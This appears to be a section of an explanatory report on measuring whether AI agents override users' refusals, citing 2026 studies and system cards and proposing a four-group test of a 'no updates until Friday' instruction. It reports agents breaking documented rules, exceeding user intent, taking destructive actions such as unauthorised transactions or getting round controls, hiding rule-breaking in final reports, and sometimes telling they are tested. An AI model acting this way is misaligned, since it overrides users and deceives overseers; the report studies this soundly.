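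A user's questions can undo the effect of pressure. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) found that agents under pressure broke documented rules in 41.7% of runs when a simulated user questioned their reasons, about the same as with no pressure. The rate was 53.7% across users who asked nothing, and 65.3% with a user who expressed trust and left the agent to work on its own. The questions did not reduce the agents' performance on a test of ability.

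AI assistants can apparently respect a user's rules without constantly interrupting the user. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) tested 17 open-weight models as personal assistants on platforms that wanted the user's data. The models that followed their users' wishes most faithfully also intruded on them least. But a simple program following fixed rules did better than the models, and adding a checklist or a filter to the models closed only a small part of the gap. For a refusal as simple as "no updates until Friday", a fixed block is likely to be more reliable than a model's judgement.

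### Results for newer models

Most of these figures come from open models or from products that have since changed. Developers publish test results for their newest models in system cards, and OpenAI's recent ones show uneven progress. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

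Half as many is a real improvement, but it is weak evidence of how often an agent would override a user's refusal, because most of those tasks probably contained no refusal. OpenAI also warns that observing no failures does not prove a model is reliable everywhere, partly because models can sometimes tell they are being tested.

In OpenAI's tests in realistic browsing and workplace settings, GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions, losing data or getting round controls.

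Lee and colleagues found that agents that had broken a rule often didn't say so in their final reports. A user who has refused an update also needs to know if the agent can't finish because the program requires the new version, so that they can reconsider. Even an agent that respects the refusal leaves the user worse informed if it doesn't explain why the job is unfinished.

### What a test of the Friday refusal would need

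These tests create conflicts on purpose, so their results don't show how often agents override users in ordinary work. *SNARE* (2026), which searched for situations likely to make coding agents overreach, found that they did so in 19.51% of tasks. Ordinary requests would presumably produce fewer cases. Nobody has published the share of real tasks that clash with a user's rules. Suppose an agent breaks 8.5% of the rules that clash with its task and gets 5,000 tasks a year. If one task in 200 involves a clash, the user can expect about two broken rules a year, but if only one in 2,000 does, the user can expect about one every five years.

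The tests also omit the most important case here, in which the user refuses a protective step that the task does not require. A laboratory could simulate the Friday example in four groups of 1,000 runs, with the same instruction on Tuesday and a genuine bulletin on Wednesday in every run.

| Group | What the bulletin offers | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A fix for a flaw that threatens only the user | Counts overrides that might be for the user's good |
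| 2 | A new menu, with no effect on security | Counts installations that protection cannot explain |
| 3 | A fix for a flaw that lets a worm spread | Shows whether danger to others changes the result |
| 4 | The same fix as group 1, after compaction has removed the refusal | Measures the effect of losing the instruction |

If agents installed the update in 60 runs of the first group and 20 of the second, the prospect of protecting the user would account for about 40 overrides per 1,000 runs. The researchers should also vary whether the user can reply, and record whether the agent asks. Some updates should have a drawback that only the user knows about, so that the researchers can measure how often an override would have helped.

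Even if an agent overrode no users in 1,000 test runs, its true override rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If a million users each faced the tested situation once a year, that rate would mean up to 3,000 overrides a year. Only the developers can make a more precise estimate, by searching the logs of real sessions for actions that a user refused and the agent later carried out, and publishing that count alongside the total number of refusals.
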